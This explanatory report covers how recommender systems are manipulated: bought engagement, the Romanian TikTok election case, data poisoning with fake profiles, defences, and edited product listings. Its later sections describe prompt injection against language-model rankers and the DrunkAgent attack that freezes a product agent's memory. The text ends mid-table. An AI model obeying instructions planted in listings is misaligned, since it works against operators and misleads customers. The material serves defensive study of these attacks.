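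Whether this is an attack depends on the test used. The fans look like ordinary customers because their accounts and their preference are real. But their clicks are misleading, because a click normally suggests that somebody noticed a product among others and wanted it, and these mainly show that a forum post was persuasive. Either way, a customer who has never heard of the forum gets the oolong in her row of recommendations, and another honest grower loses that place.

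Such groups can have very different motives. One respondent to a survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen users test comments to find out what triggers a spam and abuse filter, then share the results. Some of those users may have been spammers, and others may have been people whose harmless comments the filter kept removing. Both kinds of user probably looked the same in the respondent's logs.

Secrecy doesn't cleanly separate attacks from legitimate coordination. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes an investigation by DFRLab, a disinformation research group, into volunteers for a Romanian presidential candidate. A Telegram operation sent material to thousands of them, with instructions to personalise it before posting so that filters wouldn't flag it as repetitive. The volunteers were real people, and Albert points out that such coordination isn't necessarily illegal,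 but the instructions were clearly meant to stop the platform from recognising a coordinated campaign.

It seems better for a threat model to record what a group does and who loses from it than to decide whether its members are attackers. The response can then be milder than a ban. The tea shop could let the fans' clicks shape their own rows as usual, but give those clicks less weight when it trains the part of the model that serves other customers. This would sometimes discount a genuine craze, so the shop has to decide how often it will accept that mistake.

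### TikTok and the Romanian election

The volunteers were part of a case involving several of these attackers at once. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist whom few had taken seriously, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi came second with 19.18%.

Romania declassified intelligence documents on 4 December. According to Prompt Media's *România, exemplul european al manipulării electorale prin platforme digitale* (2026), they described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used accounts and influencers and exploited the platform's algorithms. Albert adds that the intelligence services attributed the manipulation to Russian influence operations. On 6 December the constitutional court unanimously annulled the first round, partly on the basis of these findings.

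The annulment decided a question of Romanian electoral law. It did not settle how TikTok's recommender behaved or why, and the evidence on that is patchier. An experiment by Global Witness, a campaign group, found that the "For You" feed heavily favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. Albert considers it unresolved how much of this came from manipulation and how much from ordinary users watching Georgescu's videos. A recommender that had learned from either would produce the same feed. There is also evidence that paid influencers got round TikTok's ban on political advertising.

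The most concrete figure comes from a 2025 TikTok report, cited in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). TikTok described 27,217 accounts, run through a fake-engagement provider, that tried to promote Georgescu and the political party AUR with large numbers of comments. This shows that somebody bought engagement on a large scale. But the article dates the network's activity to December 2024, after the first round, so the figure can't by itself explain Georgescu's result in November.

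A team should also be careful about inferring a state sponsor from the number of accounts. At the Cambridge index's average price for TikTok, 27,217 verifications would cost about $3,000. One comment from each account would cost about $3,800 at Surfshark's price. The real bill was probably higher, since the accounts presumably posted more than once, but a wealthy supporter could have paid it as easily as a foreign government.

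The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is examining how the company managed the risk that people would manipulate its recommender with coordinated or automated accounts, how it handled political advertising, and whether it adequately considered Romania's language and circumstances. OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* quotes TikTok's response that it strictly prohibits attempts to manipulate its systems. TikTok improved its detection and labelling before Romania reran the election in May 2025, and the EU's technology commissioner welcomed the change, according to Kroet (2025).

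The inquiry was still open on 8 October 2026, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission was asking TikTok for a considerable amount of evidence and that every other election in Europe now feeds into the case (Dima, 2026, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*). TikTok risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the Commission finds a breach. The Commission published preliminary findings against the "For You" feed on 6 November 2026, but those concern mental health (Ora de Sibiu, 2026, *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală*).

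Other operations have moved from one election to the next. Researchers found a network of more than 550 fake accounts on X during the Dutch election of October 2025, according to Prompt Media's summary of a November 2026 report by Alliance4Europe. At least 225 of the accounts had links to operators in Nigeria, and the network produced over 23,000 posts in support of far-right parties. The same accounts later appeared around the Hungarian and Swedish elections, and by August 2026 researchers had connected 8,505 accounts in Sweden to the network.

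Alliance4Europe estimates that X had removed less than 1% of the accounts identified earlier. If that is right, the operators kept nearly all of those accounts after being publicly exposed and could use them in the next campaign.

### Do real attackers work like the ones in research papers?

The fake engagement described so far requires no mathematics, but many research papers assume a far more skilled attacker who uses *gradients*. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if each part of its input changed slightly. An attacker who has the model, or a good surrogate, can use gradients to find the smallest change to the input that produces the result he wants.

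Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated ones. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the others the team examined used tricks that security people have known for decades.

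They also cite a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, in which the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. By the usual academic measure, the number of queries, the winners' attack took less effort. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the ranking might reverse if one counted hours instead. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

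Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

The system in the study most like a recommender is Facebook's spam detection. It has several layers, and the early ones stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of test queries. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. Verdicts also come late, so spammers can't easily tell which of their changes helped. An attack that works on an isolated model may fail against a system like this, and a recommender with filters before and after its ranking model has some of the same protection.

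*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, to be the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection systems.

Surveys of practitioners are consistent with this, although neither of the two main ones is about recommenders. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of 139 practitioners said they had encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. When asked for details, many described data breaches or crypto-mining, or gave no specifics. Only five (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning itself, and two of them doubted it was deliberate.

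The 2023 survey asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could actually reach. Its main figures look bad for a lot of research:

| Question | Practitioners' answers | Common research assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders get at the training data? | 71.6% no, 6.6% publicly accessible | In 13 of 16 poisoning papers, the attacker alters 10–30% of it |
| How many queries can outsiders make? | 36.5% none, 15.6% under 100, 15.5% unlimited | Most model-stealing papers need 100 to 100,000 |
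| Can they reach both the model and its inputs? | 4.1% yes | Many evasion attacks need both |

Recommenders are more exposed than the typical system in the survey in two ways. Anyone with an account can add to the interaction log, even though an operator could truthfully answer that no outsider can open it. Each refresh of a feed also works as a query, so an attacker can usually make many queries. Operators of recommenders may therefore take too much reassurance from findings about the typical system.

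The assumption that an attacker can alter 10% or more of the data is more realistic on a small platform than a large one. At a shop with 20,000 customers, an attacker needs 2,000 accounts to add one fake account for every ten real ones, which would cost $240 at the Amazon price. On a platform with 500 million users, the attacker would need 50 million accounts, which would cost more than $5 million and be hard to hide. A fake account can also click more than a real one, so the share of accounts only roughly indicates the share of the data.

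In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advise most companies against paying for models hardened to resist adversarial attacks. They note that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommenders documents no practical ones "in the wild". Here, "attack" seems to mean an input that an algorithm has optimised against the model. People manipulate recommenders all the time in other ways, and vendors openly sell fake views by the thousand. A threat model needs to cover this kind of manipulation too.

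### The attackers nobody has noticed

Skilled attackers might not show up in this evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their conference slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing data contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely. Likewise, practitioners can report only the attacks they noticed, and Grosse and colleagues warn that actual threat levels may be higher than their survey suggests.

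State operations are also hard to observe through markets because, according to Anton Dek of the Cambridge team, they often use their own closed infrastructure. He suspects, though, that they outsource some of the work to small vendors.

Defenders can get better evidence by setting traps. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that the security company built to watch real attackers. Zenity has a commercial interest in finding threats, and agents aren't recommenders, but the idea carries over. The tea shop could list a dummy kettle, buy clicks for it from several vendors, and record which accounts deliver them. This would teach the shop a lot about vendors, but nothing about a group that uses its own accounts and doesn't sell clicks.

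The possibility of undetected experts can't justify every expensive defence, because no search could ever rule them out. If two hundred cheap accounts are enough to raise a kettle's ranking, even an expert has little reason to compute a more sophisticated attack. For now, most operators should deal with bought engagement before gradient-based attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

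Operators of large political or news feeds have more reason to plan for expert attackers, because a state might pay a great deal for influence there. Expertise is also becoming easier to obtain, now that X's code is public and AI coding agents can do part of a specialist's work.

Defences also change which methods attackers choose. Once the shop discounts clicks from new accounts, the kettle seller's cheapest option may be to buy old ones, and if that stops working, he might pay someone to study the model. The shop should therefore review its list of attackers each time it blocks a cheap method.

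## How can fake behaviour corrupt what the model learns?

Bought clicks do little for a seller unless the recommender learns from them. Using them to influence what it learns is a form of *data poisoning*, which means adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers usually use *fake profiles*, which are accounts whose recorded behaviour was made up to influence the recommender. The effect is easiest to see in a recommender that works only by counting.

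### Poisoning a count

Many online shops have a row headed "People who viewed this also viewed". To fill it, a shop can use the co-visitation count, which is the number of sessions in which a visitor viewed both products in a pair. Suppose visitors to product A also viewed B in 120 sessions, C in 90 and T in 5. The row has two places, so it shows B and C.

T's seller writes a script that opens A and then T in 100 fake sessions. T's count rises to 105, above C's 90, so T replaces C and every later visitor to the teapot page sees T. If the shop also counts visitors who aren't logged in, the seller doesn't need an account.

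A shop that ranked by the bare count would show its best-sellers next to nearly everything, so real systems usually divide by popularity. Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), give the general formula:

similarity of i and j = w(i, j) / f(w(i), w(j))

Here w(i, j) is the number of times visitors viewed items i and j together, w(i) and w(j) are the total visits to each item, and f is a function that grows with those totals. For f, YouTube's published method multiplied the totals, and Amazon's took the square root of their product.

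Suppose B has 6,000 visits in total, C has 1,500 and T has 400. Each false session adds one visit to T and one co-visit. The table leaves out visits to A because they are the same for every product in the row and so don't affect the order.

| Rule | B | C | T before | T after 100 false sessions | False sessions T needs to come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only | 120 | 90 | 5 | 105 | 116 |
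| Divide by square root of visits | 1.55 | 2.32 | 0.25 | 4.70 | 44 |
| Divide by visits | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.0125 | 0.210 | 21 |

Dividing by popularity keeps best-sellers from dominating the recommendations, but it also means a seller needs far fewer false sessions to promote an obscure product. If T had 10,000 visits instead of 400, its seller would need 633 false sessions under the last rule.

YouTube's method therefore left out videos with fewer than a minimum number of views. With a minimum of 500 visits, T needs 100 more before it can appear anywhere, so the minimum now determines how many visits the seller must fake. Once T has 500 visits, 26 false sessions with A are enough to put T first in the teapot page's row, so he can use the other 74 to get T onto other pages.

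Yang and Gong treat this as a problem of allocating a limited number of false sessions. For each page, the attacker works out the fewest false sessions that would get his item into the row. He then picks the set of pages that would bring him the most viewers within his limit.

### The problem on two levels

Fake profiles can have a similar effect on a model that uses embeddings instead of a table of pairs. In the earlier example, clicks from tea drinkers pulled a coffee grinder's embedding towards tea. A fake profile therefore combines the item the attacker wants to promote with items the intended audience likes. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also describes filler items, which are added to make the profile look ordinary. The paper's own attack gives each fake rating an AI-written review to justify it.

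Researchers usually write the general problem on two levels:

```
Attacker:  choose F to maximise G(θ*)
Operator:  θ* = the θ that minimises L(θ; R and F together)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | The recorded behaviour of real users |
| F | The fake profiles that the attacker adds |
| θ | The model's parameters, including all its embeddings |
| L | The training loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data |
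| θ* | The parameters that the operator has after training |
| G | How well the trained model serves the attacker's goal, measured on real users |

The operator trains the model as usual, without knowing that some of the data is fake. The attacker chooses the fake data knowing that the operator will train on it. Researchers usually express the attacker's budget as a maximum share of fake accounts and a maximum number of items per fake account.

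G depends on what the attacker wants. In a *promotion* attack, it is normally the hit rate, which is the share of real users whose top 10 or 20 recommendations include the target item.

In a *demotion* attack, the attacker wants a rival's hit rate to fall. He can't delete real visits, so in a co-visitation system he has to lift other items above the rival's. If the row has five places, he must lift one item to push out the item in fifth place, but five to push out the item in first. On a platform that learns from blocks and reports, he can use a more direct method, such as the coordinated blocking described for Twitter's older code.

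Attackers can also aim for *general degradation*, which means making everybody's recommendations worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attribute such attacks mainly to competing platforms. Operators are more likely to notice these attacks because they lower the average quality figures that operators already watch.

An attacker can't feasibly find the best F by trying every possibility. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of options, and for 60 fake accounts that each click on 38 of 3,232 films, the result has about 8,000 digits. Most recent attacks use gradients instead. The program treats each possible click as an adjustable number, calculates which changes would raise G, makes them, and then keeps only the strongest few items in each profile.

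Attackers seldom have the operator's model, so they calculate the gradients on a surrogate they train on similar data. The resulting profiles often work on the real model too, at least in part. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *IndirectAD* that this is because different models learn from the same patterns of which items occur together. But the attack usually loses some of its effect. When Xie and colleagues tried an older attack on film ratings, it raised the hit rate by 32% on the type of model used as the surrogate, and by 16 to 22% on three other types.

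### From templates to live services

The first fake profiles came from simple templates. One template combined the target item with random items, and another combined it with very popular ones. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that defenders could detect such profiles once they worked out the fixed pattern.

The best evidence that poisoning works outside a laboratory is still the 2017 work by Yang and Gong, because they tested it on live services. They used one ordinary computer to promote 20 YouTube videos in three weeks. On average, each video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. The attack also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

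They then simulated a site with 100,000 items to see how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. An attacker who could see only the public recommendation lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew every count. Keeping the counts secret therefore gives a shop some protection, though probably less than its owners would hope.

These services have had nearly a decade to change, and the attack was designed for co-visitation counts. The later experiments below cover modern models, but they all ran on stored datasets, with no one trying to stop the attacker.

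### IndirectAD: a handful of accounts

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needs fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users. Mao and colleagues try attacks with 0.1% or 0.05%.

An attacker can promote an item indirectly by promoting a second item, the trigger, which the audience will accept more easily. Suppose a seller wants tea drinkers to see his coffee grinder. Promoting the grinder directly with fake profiles is hard, because the model places it far from anything tea drinkers buy. Instead, he promotes a tea caddy and puts the caddy and the grinder together in his fake profiles. As the model learns to recommend the caddy to tea drinkers, it also moves the grinder closer to them.

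The attacker in the experiments doesn't know the real model but has the data of half its users. The table shows hit rates in the top 20 when the number of fake accounts is 0.1% of the number of users in that half and the model under attack is WRMF, a standard model that learns an embedding for each user and item.

| Dataset | Real users | Fake accounts | Hit rate without attack | Hit rate with attack |
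|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 6,040 | 3 | 5.36% | 6.51% |

The attack's gains were small, though it used only ten fake accounts and an earlier attack with the same number achieved nothing on the books data. The 1.14% rate is for a chosen group of users with similar tastes. All the book figures for this group are multiples of one in 1,050, so the ten accounts most likely reached 12 people. For a random third of users, the rate was only 0.40%.

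The film results are weaker than they look, because the effect of a single fake account could easily be noise. The attack raised the rate from 5.82% to 6.20%, a smaller difference than the one between two runs with no attack (5.36% and 5.82%).

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the cost of creating accounts, checks on the timing of clicks, bot detection or systems that look for fraud in networks of accounts. Their result means that a few false profiles can influence a model if they get into its training data, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to get them there.

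### Sharpness-Aware Poisoning: better transfer

Xie and colleagues address the problem that fake profiles become less effective when moved from the surrogate to the real model. They argue that earlier attackers fitted their profiles too closely to one surrogate. Their program repeatedly shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most, then improves the fake profiles against the shifted version. Profiles that still work after these shifts are more likely to work on a model the attacker has never seen.

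The method adds to existing attacks, and it improved all five attacks tested. On MovieLens, one of them raised the top-20 hit rate from 4.17% to 5.12% by itself and to 6.63% with the method added. The model attacked in that test was LightGCN, which learns from the links between users and items.

This attacker has more resources than the one in *IndirectAD*. He has the real users' complete interaction data and one fake account for every 100 real users. Few outsiders could get all of that data, though an attacker can scrape some of it from public profiles and reviews.

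Fake accounts seem to have much less effect in a large catalogue. On MovieLens, which has 3,232 films, 60 fake accounts brought at least one of five promoted films to roughly 150 more people. On a set of 91,599 Amazon books, the same attack on the same type of model used 526 fake accounts and brought at least one of five promoted books to only about 26 more people. Percentages from a small film dataset are therefore not a reliable forecast for an operator with a large catalogue.

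Xie and colleagues also found that unpopular items are harder to promote in models with embeddings, because these items start further from most users. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) reported the same pattern earlier. In the co-visitation example, by contrast, obscure products were easy to promote. The kettle seller's chances therefore depend on which kind of recommender fills the row he wants to be in.

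### When the model trains on users' devices

Some recommenders use federated learning, which keeps each person's history on their phone. The phone trains on that history and sends only proposed changes to the shared model, which a server combines with those from other phones. This protects privacy, but an attacker who controls a few devices can skip the fake clicks and send any changes they choose.

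*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that targets one group of people and leaves the rest alone. In its example, a seller of health supplements wants to reach older customers, whom he identifies by purchases such as medicines and canes. His devices send changes to the model that draw the supplement towards people who buy those products and away from everyone else.

The tests used two MovieLens datasets and one from Steam, each with between 943 and 6,040 users. Malicious devices made up 0.1% or 0.2% of the total, which is about two to eight devices. In all three datasets, the promoted item appeared in the top 5 recommendations for everyone in the target group and for 4 to 6% of other users. The targeting was less selective in the top 10, where the item appeared for 12 to 58% of other users.

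The target groups can be tiny. Several of the partial results on the smallest dataset are exact sevenths, which suggests a target group of about seven people. As in the kettle example, the operator would see little sign of the attack in average accuracy, which on the larger film dataset was 7.85% with the attack and 7.83% without it.

As a defence, the server can take the median of the proposed changes instead of their average, so that a few extreme values have no influence. This blocked the attack completely on both film datasets, but on Steam the item still reached the top 10 for the whole target group. The median also made recommendations noticeably worse, because it discards most of what honest devices send, and it stopped working once 1% of devices were malicious. The operator can't inspect suspicious histories either, because they never leave the phones.

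### How long the defender has

How long a business has to catch fake behaviour depends on how often its system retrains. The tea shop's system retrains each night, so if the false sessions arrive at ten in the morning, the shop has until the evening to find them.

ByteDance's Monolith, a recommender system the company offers to other businesses, allows much less time. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Monolith*. One queue receives users' actions, and another receives the facts the model used for each recommendation. A program matches the two to produce training examples. The system trains on these as they arrive and copies the changed embeddings to the live service every few minutes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, so the system copies it only once a day, when traffic is lowest.

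A burst of false clicks can move an item's embedding in the live service within minutes. A detector that needs a week of behaviour to classify an account may still classify it correctly, but only long after the item has gained exposure.

Late detection is a problem even if the operator then deletes every false record. Suppose the shop finds the 100 false sessions after a month, and by then 120 real visitors have clicked on T because they saw it in the teapot row. After the shop removes the false sessions, T still has 125 real co-visits and 520 real visits. Its score under the last rule in the table is 0.24, well ahead of C's old score of 0.060, so T keeps its place in the row.

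Updating the live model less often would give defenders more time, but it makes recommendations worse. Liu and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. In a simulation on public advertising data, AUC fell only slightly, from 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes to 79.66% with updates every five hours. But in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18% over batch training. A company is unlikely to give up that improvement to guard against an attack that may never happen.

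As a compromise, an operator could delay only the data it trusts least. Monolith can train continuously from the queue or later from stored data. An operator with a similar design could send established customers' clicks straight to training and hold new accounts' clicks for a day or two of checks. This would disadvantage honest newcomers, because the model would be slow to learn their preferences when it has the least data about them.

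### Limits on accounts

The same difficulty affects most defences against fake profiles, because fake accounts and new customers both have short histories. The experiments above measure how well attacks succeed and how accurate recommendations are on average, but not how much a defence harms new customers, so the harms described below are mostly inferred.

The simplest defence is to limit how much one account can contribute. If the shop counts each pair of products once per account and ignores visitors who aren't logged in, T's seller needs 100 accounts for his 100 false sessions instead of one script. That may still be cheap at the prices given earlier. The shop can also count accounts less than a month old at a tenth of the normal weight, so that his 100 sessions count as 10 and T reaches only 15.

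Both rules discard real information. Browsing without an account no longer affects the row, and a product popular mainly with new customers will look less popular than it is.

To save memory, Monolith, a recommendation system, gives an ID an embedding only after that ID has appeared a minimum number of times. This would probably also stop fake accounts that click once and disappear. However, a new customer or a new seller's first product has to pass the same threshold, and an attacker can pass it by clicking more.

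Yang and Gong suggest that sites show view counts as a range rather than an exact number, so that an attacker can't calculate precisely how many false sessions he needs. In their simulation, this weakened the attack significantly. The measure is easy to recommend because it affects honest users very little, but it only makes the attacker less efficient.

### Looking for anomalies

Detectors search for accounts or patterns that don't look like real behaviour. In the teapot example, the count for A and T jumps from 5 to 105. Mao and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes like this, especially for unpopular items. A popular video that shows both products would cause the same jump, so somebody has to look at each case.

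The timing of ratings can also help reveal fake profiles. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) compares two ways of dividing a rating history into periods. With 50 fake profiles, fixed periods tended to split up the attack, and the detection rate was 59%, compared with 97% for periods that adapted to the data. The test used stored film ratings. An attacker who knows about the method can spread his activity over a longer time.

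Such clues can become outdated. Tang, Wen and Wang found in 2020 that computer-designed fake users could form clusters, so a defender who identified a few could look for the rest nearby. But the fake profiles that Xie and colleagues made in 2026 were scattered among the real users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics*, object that most detectors assume the defender already knows certain properties of the attack.

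*IndirectAD* reports that an older detector scored an AUC of at most 0.22 against its attack. Guessing would score 0.5, so the detector usually gave fake accounts lower suspicion scores than real people. Reversing the scores would have worked fairly well, but a defender would have had to know in advance to do it.

Mao and colleagues also built a simple detector that looks for unusual combinations of items. Its AUC was 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the trigger and the target. The attacker could lower this to 0.61 by putting the pair in only 30% of the profiles, but the attack's hit rate then fell from 0.74% to 0.40%. The detector was therefore useful even when it missed the attack, because avoiding detection made the attack less effective.

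The detector would still be a poor basis for banning anyone. An AUC of 0.72 means that, on average, 28% of real users look more suspicious than a fake one. In a shop with as many customers as the books dataset, that is about 6,000 real users, compared with only ten fake ones.

Even a far better detector has this problem. Suppose the tea shop has 20,000 honest customers and 200 fake accounts, and its detector flags 90% of the fake accounts and 1% of the honest ones. That is 180 fake accounts and 200 honest ones. If all 200 honest accounts belong to the 2,000 customers who joined this month, one newcomer in ten is wrongly flagged. Giving flagged accounts less weight in training, as with the oolong fans, is therefore safer than banning them.

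### Robust training

The operator can train a model that reacts less to false data instead of removing that data. Some methods give each training example a confidence level. Others make small harmful changes during training so the model learns to withstand them.

Xie and colleagues tested three defences against their attack. One removes suspected fake users, one adds the defender's own fake users to training, and one applies disturbances adjusted to each user. All three helped, but none reduced the attack's top-10 hit rate by more than about a fifth. On a standard model called BPR, for instance, the most effective defence lowered the rate from 1.81% to 1.46%.

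Training a model to react less to unusual behaviour has an advantage over detection, because the operator doesn't have to accuse anyone. A less obvious drawback is that the model will probably also learn more slowly from customers with unusual tastes and from newcomers, for whom it has only a few clicks. An operator can check this by training with and without the defence on data from a quiet period and comparing the results for accounts less than a month old.

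### Rollback

If poisoned data has reached the live model, the operator can restore an earlier copy. Monolith saves a copy of its training parameters every day. Liu and colleagues had expected to need more frequent copies, but found that when a server fails, "a model from the previous day works embarrassingly well". In their example, with 15 million daily users and 1,000 servers, one failure loses a day of learning about 15,000 people.

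Rolling back after an attack is a bigger step, since it loses that day's updates for all 15 million. A daily copy helps only if it was made before the attack began. If someone adds a few false sessions a day for two months, their effects will be in every recent copy, and the operator may not have kept an older one.

Rolling back the model gives the operator more time to work out which records are false, but the operator still has to clean the log before retraining. Established customers would hardly notice a one-day rollback. For customers who joined after the copy was made, the restored model would have no information until retraining was finished.

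## How can an item's own text or images mislead the system?

The kettle seller may not need fake clicks or profiles if he can rewrite his product page. Many recommenders use an item's title, description and pictures, especially when the item is new and has no record of user behaviour. The shop wants the seller to write these himself, so the upload is legitimate. He also doesn't have to wait for retraining, because the existing model uses the new page as soon as the shop processes it.

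### From upload to ranking

Suppose the maker of the coffee grinder uploads a new listing. The shop checks the file types, then shrinks and compresses the photos. These steps don't establish whether the listing is honest, though compression destroys some manipulated pixels.

A *content encoder* turns an item's text and photos into an embedding. It is usually a general-purpose model for language and images, followed by a small part that the shop trains on its own data. The encoder can give a lot of weight to details that a buyer would ignore, such as a caption in the corner of a photo.

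Retrieval compares only embeddings, not the listings themselves, so any mistake the encoder makes affects the results. In the earlier example, the grinder's embedding was (0.1, 0.9) and its score for Mira was 0.27, too low for a shortlist of two. Now its maker adds "a lovely gift for tea drinkers" to the title and puts a teapot in the photo. If this moves the embedding to (0.5, 0.8), the score becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.61. That is higher than the travel mug's 0.55, so the grinder gets onto the shortlist without any clicks or any false claim in the title.

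The ranking model uses more facts, so it can still reject the grinder. But if it relies on the same embedding, it may make the same mistake. A language model that reads the listing directly can make a different mistake by treating a sentence in the description as an instruction.

### Moving an embedding

Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested clothing recommenders that rank new products partly by their photos, using data on about 34,000 shoppers from each of two sites. Their strongest attacker was an insider who knew every shopper's embedding and adjusted the pixels of a photo until the product scored well for as many people as possible. On average, the number of shoppers with the product in their top five rose from 35 to over 20,000.

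An attacker with no technical knowledge was less successful but could still promote a product. He pasted a picture of best-selling jeans beside it, with a caption about matching them. In one recommender, this put the average new product in the top five for 582 Amazon shoppers, or 1.7%. A reviewer would have had little reason to reject such a photo. However, the tests placed each new product directly among 1,000 candidates, so they measured only the ranking stage. In many systems, the product would first have to get through retrieval.

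In the newest comparable study, *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) edited the covers, titles and hashtags of new short videos, but not the videos themselves. They then simulated how a platform processes uploads, including compression, resizing and sometimes cropping. An attack that altered the cover's pixels put videos in the top 500 for 91.5% of the target audience before this processing, but only 0.6% afterwards.

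Captions and hashtags survived much better. They moved a new video up the ranking by 32 percentage points on average, and the share of the target audience with the video in their top 500 rose from 1.5% to 15.2%. A place in the top 500 of the catalogue's 19,738 videos might get a video past retrieval, but it is still far below the few that a viewer sees. The attacker could check a video's exact rank for sample users up to 200 times, which real creators can rarely do. When the attacker practised on a surrogate model instead, the gain was still 24 points.

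In a control test, the same search with random words gained 25.7 of the 32 points, so most of the effect came from visible edits that the model scored too highly, regardless of their meaning. A moderator who looked only for misleading captions would miss most of the problem.

Sellers can also copy the style of successful items. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes using a language model to analyse the titles of popular items and rewrite the seller's title to resemble them, while keeping it accurate about what the product is. The full attack also adds false interaction sequences. *Band Together* (2026) reports that coordinated changes to image and text promote unpopular items more than uncoordinated ones. But those tests altered the embeddings directly, so they don't show whether a seller could produce the same effect with a real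 photo.

### Language models as rankers

Some recommenders now give a language model a customer's request and a few product descriptions, and ask it to rank the products. The model receives the operator's instructions and the sellers' descriptions as one piece of text. A seller can exploit this with *prompt injection*, planting text that a model treats as an instruction.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes experiments by Qian and colleagues in which simple text planted in a document made rankers break their instructions and favour that document. The text seemed to work equally well at the start or the end of the document.

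An item's description can mislead a ranker only if the ranker receives it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tracked seven attacks through a complete system built on Amazon product data. The system retrieved ten products, used a language model to rerank them, and passed the top five to a language model that recommended three. Earlier studies had assumed that the altered product always reached the last model.

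The table covers products that were in tenth place before the attack. The retrieval figures are averages over two search methods.

| Planted text | Products still retrieved | Outcome in the full system |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction to the model | 59% | Mostly fails |
| Text that another language model refined by trial and error | 92% | Still works, but less often |
| Word sequences calculated with gradients | 75% | Succeeds less than 2% of the time |

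Retrieval accidentally acted as a filter, because adding an irrelevant instruction to a kettle's description makes it a worse match for a kettle search. But in tests that skipped retrieval, the reranker raised the attacks' success by 16.5% on average, because it moved the altered products up the list before the final language model read them.

Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model known to be easy to manipulate, so the attacks that worked may be less effective against stronger models. The gradient attacks failed even though the attacker had full access to the model, which is another reason for most operators to worry about simpler methods first.

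A seller may be able to mislead the system without giving it an instruction. *GEO-Bench* (2026) tests short passages of persuasive product copy that never address the model. An attacking language model writes a passage, receives the product's resulting rank, and tries again. The result reads like ordinary advertising, and some of it would probably be acceptable if a human copywriter had written it. But the seller has tuned it to whatever raises the product's rank, which may have little to do with what a buyer needs to know.

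### Agents that keep a memory

Some experimental recommenders give every customer and every product its own language-model agent that keeps notes. For example, as customers choose or reject a kettle, the kettle's agent revises its notes on who likes it. These revisions should gradually correct a seller's exaggerations.

*Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents DrunkAgent, an attack that stops a product's agent from correcting its memory. The attacker sees only public data, such as titles and reviews, and can change only the description of their own product. They develop the new description on a surrogate that uses the language model Llama 3. One part of the description promotes the product, and the other gets the product's agent to repeat that promotion instead of writing new notes, so the memory stays as the attacker wrote it.

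Yang and colleagues attacked three systems, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. AgentCF ranks products using the agents' current memories, AgentRAG also looks up older notes about the customer, and AgentSEQ adds the customer's purchase history. The table shows how often the promoted product ranked first, before and after the attack, on three Amazon datasets.

| System | CDs and vinyl | Office products | Musical instruments |
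|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCF | 5% → 40% | 3% → 24% | 4% → 23% |
| AgentRAG | 5% → 31% | 5% → 18% | 2% → 13% |
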